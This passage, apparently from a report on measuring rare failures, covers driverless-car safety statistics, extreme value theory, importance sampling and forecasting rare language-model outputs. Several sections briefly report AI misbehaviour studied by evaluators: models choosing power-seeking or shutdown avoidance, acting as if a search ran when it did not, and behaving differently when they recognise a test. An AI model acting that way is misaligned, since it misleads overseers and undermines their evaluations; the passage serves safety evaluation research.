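California replaced these reports in rules it finalised on 28 April 2026, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that stakeholders wanted companies to report system failures that affect driving instead, to avoid many reports of deactivations unrelated to safety. Companies must also report hard braking, immobilised vehicles and miles travelled, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Counting immobilised vehicles is useful because it captures some cases, missing from crash statistics,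 where a car could not handle a situation and help did not arrive in time.

### Working out what would have happened without help

A hospital can fairly easily measure how often an X-ray program would fail without human help. Reading a scan doesn't change it, so the hospital can record the program's best answer for every scan, including those it defers to a human, and compare the answers with a reference diagnosis. This is harder for self-driving cars, because an intervention changes what happens next. If a safety monitor brakes and nobody gets hurt, the braking may have prevented a crash or been needless.

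Salako and Muhammad explain how to label such events. If the monitor let the car carry on and nothing else intervened, the later sensor data show whether that was safe. If the monitor stepped in, an analyst has to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention. Terrosi and colleagues, whom they cite, recorded simulated drives and replayed them with the monitor switched on to see which accidents it prevented. Schwall and colleagues started from real drives on public roads and modelled the path the automated car would have taken and, in some cases, how other road users would have responded.

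Whether an intervention prevented a crash depends on the analyst's model of what the software would have done. One entry in Salako and Muhammad's invented log has a car 22.4 metres from an object and closing at 7.3 metres per second when the monitor intervenes. If neither changes speed, they collide in about 3.1 seconds. Suppose the object keeps its speed and the car's own software would have braked at a moderate 3 metres per second squared. Braking would use 7.3²/(2 × 3), or about 8.9 metres, of the gap. The software would have to start braking within the remaining 13.5 metres, which the car closes in 1.85 seconds. An analyst would therefore count the intervention as needless if the model has the software braking after 1.5 seconds, but as a prevented crash if the model has it braking after two.

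Small differences of this kind can largely determine the estimated failure rate. Suppose drivers took control 200 times in a million miles. If one plausible model predicts that four of those events would have ended in crashes and another predicts 20, the estimated crash rate without human help differs by a factor of five. More driving would not close that gap. Analysts can check a simulator against drives in which nobody intervened, because the real outcome is known, but those drives are mostly easier than the ones they want to reconstruct. They should therefore report the result under each plausible model.

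A vehicle that asks for remote assistance and gets none will most likely stop. Aurora says that a truck should respond to an unanswered request with a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Removing the remote staff might therefore cause more blocked lanes than crashes, unless the developer also made the vehicle decide for itself. To estimate how often it would decide wrongly, the developer could have it log its own best answer with every request, before the agent replies. For the bus in Austin, the log would show whether the car's own answer was to wait.

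## Predicting rare failures from milder or more frequent ones

Near misses and minor failures happen more often than severe failures, so testers can count them much sooner. If there were one severe failure for every 50 minor ones, a tester could estimate the number of severe failures by counting the minor ones and dividing by 50. This works only if both kinds arise from the same process and the ratio between them stays the same.

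The ratio of serious crashes to injury crashes can differ even between two groups of drivers on the same streets. In Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have one serious crash for about every 18 injury crashes. At that ratio, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have included about ten serious ones, but they included only three. A fleet that averaged ten would have three or fewer only about 1% of the time. One likely reason for the difference is that almost half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, which tend to be milder.

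### The dispute over accident ratios

In the 1930s the accident researcher Herbert Heinrich concluded from about 50,000 workplace incidents that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 incidents without injury. Safety managers still draw these numbers as a triangle. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, identify two claims behind it. The first is that the numbers of minor and severe accidents form such a triangle, and the second is that minor and severe accidents have similar causes. A manager who accepts both claims will expect to prevent deaths by preventing minor accidents.

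The safety writer Fred Manuele objected that fatal accidents often happen without warning from minor ones. A warehouse that issues gloves may halve the number of cut fingers without making its forklifts any safer. According to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, Manuele also noted that Heinrich changed the ratio in later editions without explaining why. Nobody can check the original ratio, because Heinrich's data are no longer available.

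Yorio and Moore used data from 27,446 American mines between 2000 and 2012 to test whether a mine's accidents in one year predicted a death there in the next. The table shows how much each additional event multiplied the odds of a death the following year.

| Additional event | Effect on the odds of a death next year | Effect after allowing for hours worked and the other events |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | × 6.6 | × 1.37 |
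| Injury with lost or restricted days | × 1.10 | no clear effect |
| Other reportable injury | × 1.19 | no clear effect |
| Reportable incident without injury | × 1.08 | × 1.02 |

Most of the apparent effect comes from mine size, since larger mines have more accidents of every kind. The remaining effect supports Heinrich's weaker claim that minor events carry some information about deaths, but not a fixed ratio. Injuries without lost days predicted deaths slightly better than injuries with lost days, the opposite of the order expected from Heinrich's triangle. The expected order returned when Yorio and Moore instead grouped mines by total days lost, so the result depends on how researchers define severity.

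### Measuring how near a near miss was

A near miss is more informative if the tester records how close it came to a crash. Traffic engineers often use time to collision, which is how long two road users would take to hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. Two cars 20 metres apart and closing at 10 metres per second have a time to collision of two seconds. A crash has a time to collision of zero, so near misses and crashes lie on the same scale.

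Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Engineers use it to estimate the height of a flood that comes once in 1,000 years from a much shorter record. An ordinary statistical fit mostly reflects typical values, which reveal little about the extremes. In the most common version of extreme value theory, the analyst sets a high threshold and keeps only the values above it. If the threshold is high enough, the amounts by which they exceed it approximately follow the same family of curves for a wide range of data:

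P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets how quickly larger excesses become rare, and the shape ξ sets how that decline continues further out. When ξ is close to zero, each equal step outwards divides the probability by the same factor. A positive ξ makes very large values more likely than that, and a negative ξ gives the values a maximum.

Borsos, Farah and colleagues (2020), in *Are collision and crossing course surrogate safety indicators transferable?*, applied this to two days of video from a junction in Minsk. They looked at cars turning left in front of oncoming traffic and found 48 encounters with a time to collision below four seconds. They put a minus sign in front of each time, so that the closest encounters had the largest values. The threshold was then −4, and a crash exceeded it by 4. The fit gave σ = 0.970 and ξ = −0.199, so the probability that such an encounter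 ends in a crash is

(1 − 0.199 × 4/0.970)^(1/0.199) ≈ 0.0002

With unrounded figures, Borsos and colleagues got one crash in 5,885 near misses. At 24 near misses a day, that is one crash every 245 days. The accident records for 1999 to 2009, before the filming, contain five crashes of this type, or one every 800 days. The predicted crash rate was about three times too high, or somewhat less if drivers left minor crashes unreported.

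However, 48 near misses are too few to estimate the curve's shape precisely. The 95% interval for ξ runs from −0.436 to 0.036. If σ stays at 0.970, the upper end implies a crash every two days, and the lower end implies that a crash is impossible.

The choice of method matters just as much. Borsos and colleagues also tried block maxima, an older version of the theory that takes the most extreme value from each block of data, here each encounter. They also tried a second measure, T2, the time the second car needs to reach the point where the paths cross. Unlike time to collision, T2 also covers cars that would narrowly miss each other. The table shows how widely the predictions from the same video varied.

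| Measure and method | Near misses in two days | Predicted days between crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision under 3.5 s, block maxima | 31 | 0.88 |
| Time to collision under 5 s, block maxima | 100 | 4.9 |
| T2 under 2 s, excesses over a threshold | 130 | 28 |
| Time to collision under 4 s, excesses over a threshold | 48 | 245 |

Without the crash record, an analyst could easily have chosen a method whose prediction was wrong by a factor of several hundred. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes a similar problem in driving data. Extreme value methods needed far less driving than conventional hypothesis tests, and their estimates agreed with traffic statistics, but their accuracy depended heavily on which measure of danger was used.

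### Checking the predictions against crash records

*The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation* (Songchitruksa and Tarko, 2006) compared predictions with crash records at 12 junctions. Seven predictions fell within the range consistent with those records, though each was based on only eight hours of observation. Simulations in the paper suggested that three to six weeks of observation would give an estimate about as precise as four years of crash counts, which would save a lot of time if the method is otherwise sound.

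Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, replaced the video with a simulator in which a machine-learning model, trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic, controlled the vehicles. They simulated one rush hour five times at each of five junctions in Leeds, fitted a statistical model to the near misses and compared its predictions with police records for 2021 to 2023. When they fitted each run separately and averaged the results, all five predictions fell within the 95% intervals for the actual crash rates, with an average error of 0.61 crashes a year. Pooling the runs reduced the average error to 0.56, but only three predictions fell within the intervals.

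This is a weak test because each junction had only one to eight recorded crashes, so the intervals are wide. A guess of 1.5 crashes a year at every junction would also have fallen within all five intervals. A guess of one crash a year everywhere would have had an average error of 0.53, slightly lower than that of either version of the method. But the method did correctly identify the junction with the most crashes without using any crash records.

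The simulated cars also crashed sometimes, but counting those crashes gave absurd results. At one junction the estimate was 47,304 crashes a year, where the police had recorded fewer than three. At other junctions, the simulated cars never crashed. Liu and colleagues think this is because the training data contained many near misses but hardly any crashes. So a simulator can produce fairly realistic near misses without producing realistic crashes.

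The method is more reliable for comparing places than for predicting how many crashes each will have. *Freeway safety estimation using extreme value theory approaches* (2014), which analysed 4,189 lane changes, recommends comparing roads by how extreme their near misses are expected to become over a given period, because that estimate varied much less than the estimated number of crashes.

### A car that fails on one kind of object

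Imagine a driverless car that keeps a generous distance and almost never has even a minor crash. It has a few hundred mild near misses in a 200,000-mile test, and an analyst uses them to predict 0.1 crashes per million miles. But the car's software does not recognise overturned trailers. About once in a million miles, the car meets one in its lane and hits it at full speed. The true rate is therefore 1.1 crashes per million miles, 11 times the prediction.

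The test has an 82% chance of including no overturned trailer. The near misses happened because the car braked slightly late, but it does not brake for an overturned trailer at all, so they are no evidence of how often it will hit one. Driving further on roads without overturned trailers would make the analyst more confident in the estimate without correcting it.

The tester might find the fault by instead recording how confidently the software detects every object the car passes. A trailer lying on the verge could then produce a very low score without endangering the car. Someone would need another source, such as a separate sensor, to know the trailer was there, since the car's own log would not include it.

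### Forecasting rare answers from language models

Even when a language model gives a harmless answer, a tester can measure how close it came to giving a harmful one. The same query can produce different answers, each with its own probability. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the probability that a query produces an unwanted answer, called the query's elicitation probability. A query that produces one once in 10,000 attempts will almost always look safe to a tester who tries it once. For a specific answer, researchers can calculate the probability from the model's word probabilities, without waiting for the answer to appear.

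Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Let S be the share of queries that score above a given value ψ. Extreme value theory suggests that among the highest scores, log S falls along a straight line:

log S = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n then gives the score that one query in n exceeds:

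ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest 1% have at least a 10^-6 chance of producing the unwanted answer, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least a 10^-4 chance. The exponent shrinks by a third between the two groups, from 6 to 4. If the scores follow a straight line, it shrinks by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. One query in 10,000 would then have at least a 0.2% chance, and one in 100,000 at least a 1.7% chance.

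If the line held throughout the tail, the failure rate over all queries would be about 1.3 in a million. A tester who only counted failures would need about 2.3 million queries without a failure to show that the rate was no higher than that. The riskiest thousandth of queries would cause about nine-tenths of the failures, and the test behind the forecast would contain only about one of those queries. The forecast needs far fewer queries because it assumes that the line continues.

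For their main experiment, Jones and colleagues used 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They had a language model write 100,000 queries for each question, and measured how likely four models from 2024 or earlier were to give a particular harmful answer. They then hid most of the queries and tried to forecast the highest probability among them. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, compared with 72% across all the test sizes they tried.

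They compared this with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries and uses it to predict the highest score. The table gives each method's average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the prediction is off by a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of any query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
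| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one unwanted answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Since 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Many of these errors concerned tiny probabilities, where forecasting one in a billion instead of one in a million might not change a developer's decision.

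Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The forecasts from the ten highest scores were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. An unbiased method would be too low about half the time, so the new method tends to overestimate.

The chance of at least one unwanted answer can be high even if no single query is very risky. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing one, the chance that at least one does is 63%. A developer who blocks only the riskiest queries would hardly reduce that risk.

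A particular sentence is only a stand-in for harm, since a model can give the same information in many wordings. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment, sampling at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checking for a key term anywhere in the answer. The method predicted 75% of the cases in which no test query produced the term more than half the time but one of the hidden queries did.

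They also forecast how often a model would choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions, varying the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives the model). Forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were wrong by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. The advantage was smaller, with errors of 0.14 and 0.18, when no test prompt had made the unwanted choice more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

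### When the test lacks a kind of query

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. This was true in their experiments because they split one collection of queries in two. It may not hold in deployment, where users find new uses for a model and attackers change their queries when the old ones fail. The experiments also covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to a billion in deployment is a millionfold increase.

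*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also forecasts the risk of unseen queries, using 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. It randomly assigns 30% of the 7,725 queries to the test and the rest to simulated deployment. With 25 paraphrases each, nearly all the requests must appear in both parts. The experiment therefore tests whether the method works for new wordings, but not for new kinds of request.

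Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method of Jones and colleagues on real user prompts marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models they tested. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times lower than the highest probability among another 2,050. Jones and colleagues' forecasts were less often too low. This may be because they generated the queries for each question by giving one model a single set of instructions, so the queries were probably more alike than real prompts.

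Schwarzer and Niekum divide the forecast's error into several parts. Chance variation in the highest test scores usually makes the forecast slightly too high. Scores that follow a curve instead of a straight line can push the forecast either way. A test that happens to contain none of a rare, risky kind of input always makes the forecast too low, and this error can be very large.

In a simulated version of the trailer problem, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal. About 0.15% of the grids contain many traps, and the rest contain none. A test of 96 grids has an 87% chance of including no traps, while a deployment of 1,920 grids has a 94% chance of including some. The agent's results on grids without traps are little help in predicting what it will do when it meets traps.

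In importance sampling, testers include more of the risky inputs and correct for this afterwards. Schwarzer and Niekum instead trained the agent to make the forecast more accurate, which cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of 14. In a similar experiment with a language model that had to keep a password secret, the error fell by a factor of about 60. Such training needs a safeguard, because a model can become more predictable by becoming worse. Without one, the forecast for the password model improved, but the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 11% to more than 50%. The training sets also contained the rare traps and attacks, so the method cannot be expected to correct forecasts for kinds of input that developers never included.

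## Producing rare failures on purpose and correcting for it

Forecasts from near misses or from the highest scores depend on an assumption about how the tail continues. Testers can avoid that assumption by making severe failures more common in the test than in real use, then scaling the measured failure rate back down. To do this, testers need good information about how often each kind of case occurs in real use.

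### What plain sampling costs

In plain sampling, the tester draws cases as often as they occur in use and counts the failures. As in RAND's calculation for driving deaths, the precision depends on how many failures occur, and a relative error of 10% requires about 100. If the system fails once in a million trials, that takes

100 ÷ (1/1,000,000) = 100 million trials

Kim, Gu and colleagues calculate in the same way that measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 takes 10 million trials (*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, 2026). These figures give a standard error of 10%, so about a third of estimates will be off by more than that. To be 95% sure of coming within 10%, a tester needs 384 failures, which takes about 384 million trials if the failure rate is one in a million.

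OpenAI has tried plain sampling on conversations close to real traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take conversations that users had with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automatic grader checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies with each kind is the forecast of how often the new model will produce it once released.

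Most forecasts came within a factor of two to five of the rate after release, although several of these behaviours occurred in fewer than 20 replies per 100,000. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for replies in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 such replies per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between their test software and the live service, so a larger sample would not have corrected it. A forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it was about as accurate overall, because many of the rates hardly changed.

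Direct estimates become less precise as failures get rarer. After GPT-5.4's release, the team searched about 700,000 real replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, assuming that the search would notice anything that appeared at least ten times. A behaviour is almost certain to appear that often only if it occurs at least about once in 35,000 replies, or an average of 20 times in a sample of 700,000. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing even once in a million. For such failures, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more risky conversations and correcting for the bias this introduces.

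### How importance sampling works

Suppose that on one trip in 10,000 a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, and a driverless car hits 1% of these pedestrians. If the car has no other fault, it crashes on one trip in a million. A tester with a simulator runs only 20,000 trips but puts such a pedestrian in half of them. Each of those trips gets a weight, which is its real frequency divided by its frequency in the test:

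0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002

About 100 of the 10,000 pedestrians get hit. Counting each hit as 0.0002 of a crash gives 0.02 crashes in 20,000 trips, or one per million trips, which is the correct rate. The estimate comes from about 100 crashes, so its relative error is about 10%. Plain sampling needs 5,000 times as many trips to get the same relative error.

The general formula uses p(x) for the probability of case x in real use and q(x) for its probability in the test. Let f(x) be 1 if the system fails on that case and 0 if it doesn't. Then

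failure rate = Σ p(x) f(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × f(x)

The two sums are equal because q(x) cancels. The second is an average over test cases, so the tester can estimate it by adding up the weights p(x)/q(x) of the failures and dividing by the number of test cases. On average over many tests, this estimate equals the true failure rate, provided that every failing case that can occur in use could also enter the test.

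The ideal test would contain only failures, in the same proportions as in real use. Every weight would then equal the failure rate, so a single trial would be enough to find it. Nobody can build that test without already knowing all the failures, so testers try to approximate it.

### Why the estimate can be confidently wrong

An approximation that leaves out part of the danger usually gives an answer that is too low. Suppose the car has a second fault, unknown to the tester, that causes a crash on one ordinary trip in 200,000. This raises its true crash rate from one in a million to six in a million. The test includes 10,000 ordinary trips, so there is a 95% chance that none of them reveals the fault. If none does, the tester will still report one crash in a million, with an error of 10%.

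In the other 5% of tests, one ordinary trip ends in a crash. Ordinary trips have a weight of about 2, so that crash raises the estimate to about 101 in a million. The average over many such tests is still six in a million, as the formula implies, but a tester normally runs only one test.

A tester who leaves out ordinary trips to save time will never find the second fault. Including some ordinary trips is a standard safeguard, partly because it also limits the weights. If a tenth of the test comes from the operational profile, no case can have a weight above 10. But those ordinary cases provide no more information than a plain test of the same size. By the rule of three, 10,000 ordinary trips without a crash are compatible with up to 300 crashes per million. To trust the estimate of one in a million, the tester needs another reason to believe ordinary trips are safe.

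### Rare outputs of language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) sets out this problem for language models and tests several solutions on very small ones. The rare event was a harmless one, in which the model's first choice for the next word after a random input was one particular word. Wu and Hilton picked words with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each method about 65,000 runs of the model. To estimate the true probabilities for comparison, they ran the model on 4.3 billion random inputs. A one-in-a-billion event occurs only about four times in that many runs, so the reference values are rough for the rarest words.

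Importance sampling gave the best estimates overall, followed by a method that fits a distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolates it. However, importance sampling has to find at least one input that triggers the event. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that for the rarest words it often finds none, so its estimate is zero.

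Kim and colleagues made the search easier by using primary-school maths problems with interchangeable names and numbers. Each problem had about 100,000 versions, and the mistakes clustered in a few of them. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of the errors by gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, came when one of the fractions was 2/7. The researchers' program ran a batch of versions, noted which names and numbers appeared in the failures, and drew those more often in the next batch. After ten rounds, it reweighted the results to estimate the failure rate if all versions were equally likely.

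The largest saving was a factor of 156, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem. In that test, the model answered each version 16 times and the majority answer counted, which removes random mistakes and leaves consistent ones. With four answers per version, the method saved almost nothing on the same problem. In most comparisons, the saving was less than a factor of five.

Kim and colleagues also repeated their estimates 100 times to check that about 99 of the 100 resulting 99% intervals contained the true rate. They knew the true rate because they had already run every version of each problem many times. Someone testing a new system for a truly rare failure would not know it, and so could not make this check. The researchers also compared models on one of the problems at failure rates of 0.025 to 0.061%, or between three and four nines of reliability, which are not extremely low.

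*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies importance sampling to a model's answers instead of its inputs, to estimate the probability that a given request produces a harmful answer. The test answers come from a second model that produces harmful answers more often. Each harmful answer gets a weight equal to the probability that the model under test would have written it, divided by the probability that the second model would.

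Results in the same paper show why such a method is needed. Llama-3.1-8B looked safe when it answered each of 313 harmful requests once, because it complied with only 1.6% of them. After 10,000 answers to each request, it had complied at least once with 74% of them.

The researchers report that importance sampling matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. At that rate, a plain sample of 500 would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answers. But their check is weak for probabilities this low, because they compared the estimates with 10,000 plain answers per request, which would contain one harmful answer on average and often none. They also left out requests whose plain sample contained no harmful answers. One probability listed in the paper is five in a trillion, far too low for 10,000 answers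 to confirm.

That figure also varied greatly with the wording. Among 25 rewordings that kept the request's meaning and were not designed to trick the model, the riskiest had an estimated probability of 1.5 in 1,000. To estimate a failure rate in use, a developer would therefore need to know how often people choose each wording.

The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders cannot apply it to most commercial models. It also relies on an automatic judge. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, a true rate of one in 10,000 will look like 11 in 10,000, and taking more samples won't correct the error.

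### Reaching a rare failure in steps

Subset simulation approaches the failure gradually, so the tester doesn't have to guess in advance which cases are dangerous. It needs a score for how close each case came to failing. For a simulated drive, this could be the smallest gap between the car and any other road user. The probability of a crash is then a product of larger probabilities:

P(crash) = P(gap below 4 m) × P(gap below 2.5 m, given below 4 m) × … × P(crash, given the last threshold)

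If there are six factors of one in ten, the result is one in a million.

The tester starts with 1,000 random drives and keeps the 100 with the smallest gaps. If those gaps are all below 4 metres, about a tenth of drives have a gap that small. The tester then makes small random changes to these 100 drives until there are 1,000 again, rejecting any change that widens the gap beyond 4 metres. The rules for accepting changes also preserve how common each kind of drive is relative to the others. The tester again keeps the 100 drives with the smallest gaps, which occur in about one random drive in 100, and repeats the procedure.

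Estimating the six factors takes 5,500 drives: 1,000 for the first and 900 for each of the other five. If all the drives were independent, each factor would have a relative error of 9.5% and their product an error of about 23%. Plain sampling would need 18.5 million drives for the same precision. In practice the product's error is larger than 23%, because the altered drives resemble the ones they came from.

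Subset simulation can miss a type of failure if the score doesn't reflect how close a drive came to it. For example, a car that fails to recognise overturned trailers may pass one at the roadside with an ordinary gap. The tester discards that drive at the first step and keeps near misses with other cars, and small changes to those are unlikely to put a trailer in the road.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies subset simulation with a program called RARETRAP. The program needs only the model's replies, so it also works on commercial models. The paper studies replies that waste computing power because they run to at least 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words) or keep repeating themselves. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on its high reasoning setting, RARETRAP estimated that 3.4 prompts in 10,000 would produce a reply of at least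 20,000 tokens. The estimate took 3,700 prompts, and a plain test of that size would probably have produced only one or two such replies.

In four settings where plain sampling was practical, the average of five RARETRAP estimates fell within the interval estimated by plain sampling. Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities those comparisons covered.

RARETRAP turns random numbers into 40-token strings using another language model's vocabulary, so its prompts are nothing like ordinary requests. A safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude, and a model called Phi-4-reasoning produced more than 20,000 tokens on every prompt in its test. Changing the model that supplied the vocabulary changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. For one Nvidia model, the estimated probability of an overlong reply fell from 55% to 0.9%. Developers can use the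 estimates to compare models on the same prompts, but Eshra and colleagues say that readers should treat the figures "not as estimates of deployment prevalence".

Parulekar and Liu use a similar stepwise method inside small language models. They vary the internal values from which the model chooses a word, rather than searching for an input that triggers a rare word. This avoids many of the zero estimates, but the tester must assume how those values are distributed in normal use, and a wrong assumption biases the result. When they penalised underestimates heavily, an older method that tends to overestimate performed better. A tester mainly worried about missing a catastrophic failure might therefore prefer the older method.

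### Faster driving tests in simulation

Driving researchers have reported much larger savings. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained simulated traffic to endanger a driverless car. Most vehicles behaved as in recorded traffic, but at critical moments a selected vehicle became more likely to make a dangerous move. On a simulated 400-metre stretch of highway, the car crashed about once in 6.3 million runs in ordinary traffic and once in 312 runs in the trained traffic. Each crash in the trained traffic therefore had to count, on average, as about a twenty-thousandth of a crash.

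Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million runs with ordinary traffic. The trained traffic gave the same crash rate in about 91,000 runs, or 2,100 times fewer. Feng and colleagues report speed-ups of 1,000 to 100,000 times across their experiments. They also drove a real car on two test tracks while a computer supplied virtual traffic around it.

One of their failed training schemes produced traffic that caused more and more crashes as training went on, but the resulting estimate of the crash rate was too low. This can happen if training leads the traffic to cause one kind of crash very often and the others seldom. The number of crashes in a test is therefore a poor guide to whether its estimate is right.

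Long and crowded scenes are harder because a drive's weight is the product of the weights of its altered decisions. If the simulator makes ten decisions twice as likely as in real traffic, the drive's weight is 1/1,024. With 30 such decisions, it is about one in a billion. A few drives with unusually large weights can then dominate the estimate. According to *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, importance sampling can become severely inefficient in complex scenes, and many methods handle only short scenes with few moving objects. Feng and colleagues reduced the problem by leaving most decisions unaltered.

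Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, instead choose test cases from recordings of everyday driving. They aim for a selection that resembles real driving overall but also covers the high-risk cases. If high-risk cases are more common in the selection than on the road, testers must still give them less weight when estimating a crash rate.

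### Errors in simulated traffic and sensors

Weighting adjusts the results to match the event frequencies built into the simulator, which may differ from those on the road. If real drivers cut in dangerously three times as often as simulated ones, the estimated rate of such crashes will be a third of the true rate. Running more simulations narrows the confidence interval but doesn't correct this error.

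Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, describe simulating events at realistic frequencies as a long-standing problem, because real traffic is complicated and dangerous events are rare. They train a simulator on recorded vehicle movements and add components that adjust how it generates dangerous events. Those adjustments need reliable data on how often such events happen, and data on the rarest kinds are scarce. A simulator not calibrated to such data can be very inaccurate, like the one that produced 47,304 crashes a year at a junction in Leeds.

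Sensors are a separate source of error. In Feng and colleagues' track tests, the surrounding vehicles existed only in software, so the tests could not measure how often the car's cameras would miss a real one. The simulated car crashed about 0.16 times per million runs. If missed vehicles caused one more crash per million runs, the true rate would be about seven times the estimate.

### Finding failures and measuring their rate

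In red teaming, people or programs search for inputs that make a system fail. This can reveal faults worth fixing, but the share of attempts that succeed does not measure how often the system fails in use. The same is true of the 9% error rate on OpenAI's difficult conversations about self-harm.

OpenAI's results show how much failure rates on difficult test prompts can differ from those in real use. The company tests each model on prompts that caused misbehaviour in the past. On the extremism prompts, neither GPT-5.2 nor GPT-5.4 gave any bad replies, yet the rate in real use rose from 0.8 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 4.6 with GPT-5.4. On the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, bad replies fell from 7.7% to zero between the two models, while the rate in real use fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000.

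Williams and colleagues looked at 13 cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Deployment Simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in seven. In three of the other six, neither model gave any bad replies to the difficult prompts, so they provided no prediction.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test, and weighting cannot correct for behaviour that occurs only during testing. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for the simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

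Red teaming can still help a tester estimate a rate, because it reveals which cases to sample more often. Suppose a red team finds that a chatbot gives dangerous advice in a third of conversations about a certain combination of medicines. If one conversation in 200,000 is of this kind, according to the operational profile in the developer's records, the fault causes about 1.7 failures per million conversations.

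### When the assumed profile is wrong

An error in the profile carries over directly to the estimate. In the parked-van example, the tester assumed that a pedestrian steps out on one trip in 10,000. If the true frequency near a school is one in 2,000, the car will crash there on five trips in a million instead of one. The tester doesn't have to repeat the simulations, since the car still hits 1% of the pedestrians and only the weight changes.

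Wiesbrock proposes a way to build such a profile for complicated surroundings, using automatic trains as the main example. An engineer states how often each condition occurs and how conditions depend on one another, such as how temperature depends on the season. Software then calculates the probability of every combination. If the train moves to a different line, the engineer can change the frequencies and reweight the old test results.

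For chatbots, the profile can quickly become outdated. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 with recent private conversations. Misbehaviour rates also typically varied more over the life of a single model than from one model to the next, although updates to the models' instructions may explain some of this.

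These comparisons cover fairly common behaviours and users who mostly did familiar things. Weighting cannot help with entirely new uses, because a tester cannot give more weight to a kind of case the test does not contain.

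## Failures not yet seen and how fast they run out

A developer can estimate how often a system will fail in ways nobody has seen yet by counting how many times each known fault has appeared. There are probably many faults left to find if most of the known ones have appeared only once, and few if nearly all have appeared many times.

### A system with many kinds of fault

Suppose a driverless car has many kinds of fault, and each kind causes failures at its own average rate of λ per mile. The fleet drives T miles, and engineers repair every fault that appears. Under the Poisson model, a fault has a probability of e^(−λT) of not appearing in that distance. If it appears, the repair reduces its rate to zero. If it doesn't, it continues to cause failures at rate λ. On average, it therefore contributes λe^(−λT) to the failure rate after the repairs. Adding up all the faults gives the rate that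 remains:

r(T) = Σ λe^(−λT)

After 10 million miles, faults that occur about once in 10 million miles contribute most to the remaining failure rate. Each adds an average of 0.037 failures per million miles. A fault that occurs once in a million miles adds only 0.00005, because the engineers have almost certainly found it. They have probably not found a fault that occurs once in a billion miles, but it is so rare that it adds only 0.001.

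### Counting the faults seen once

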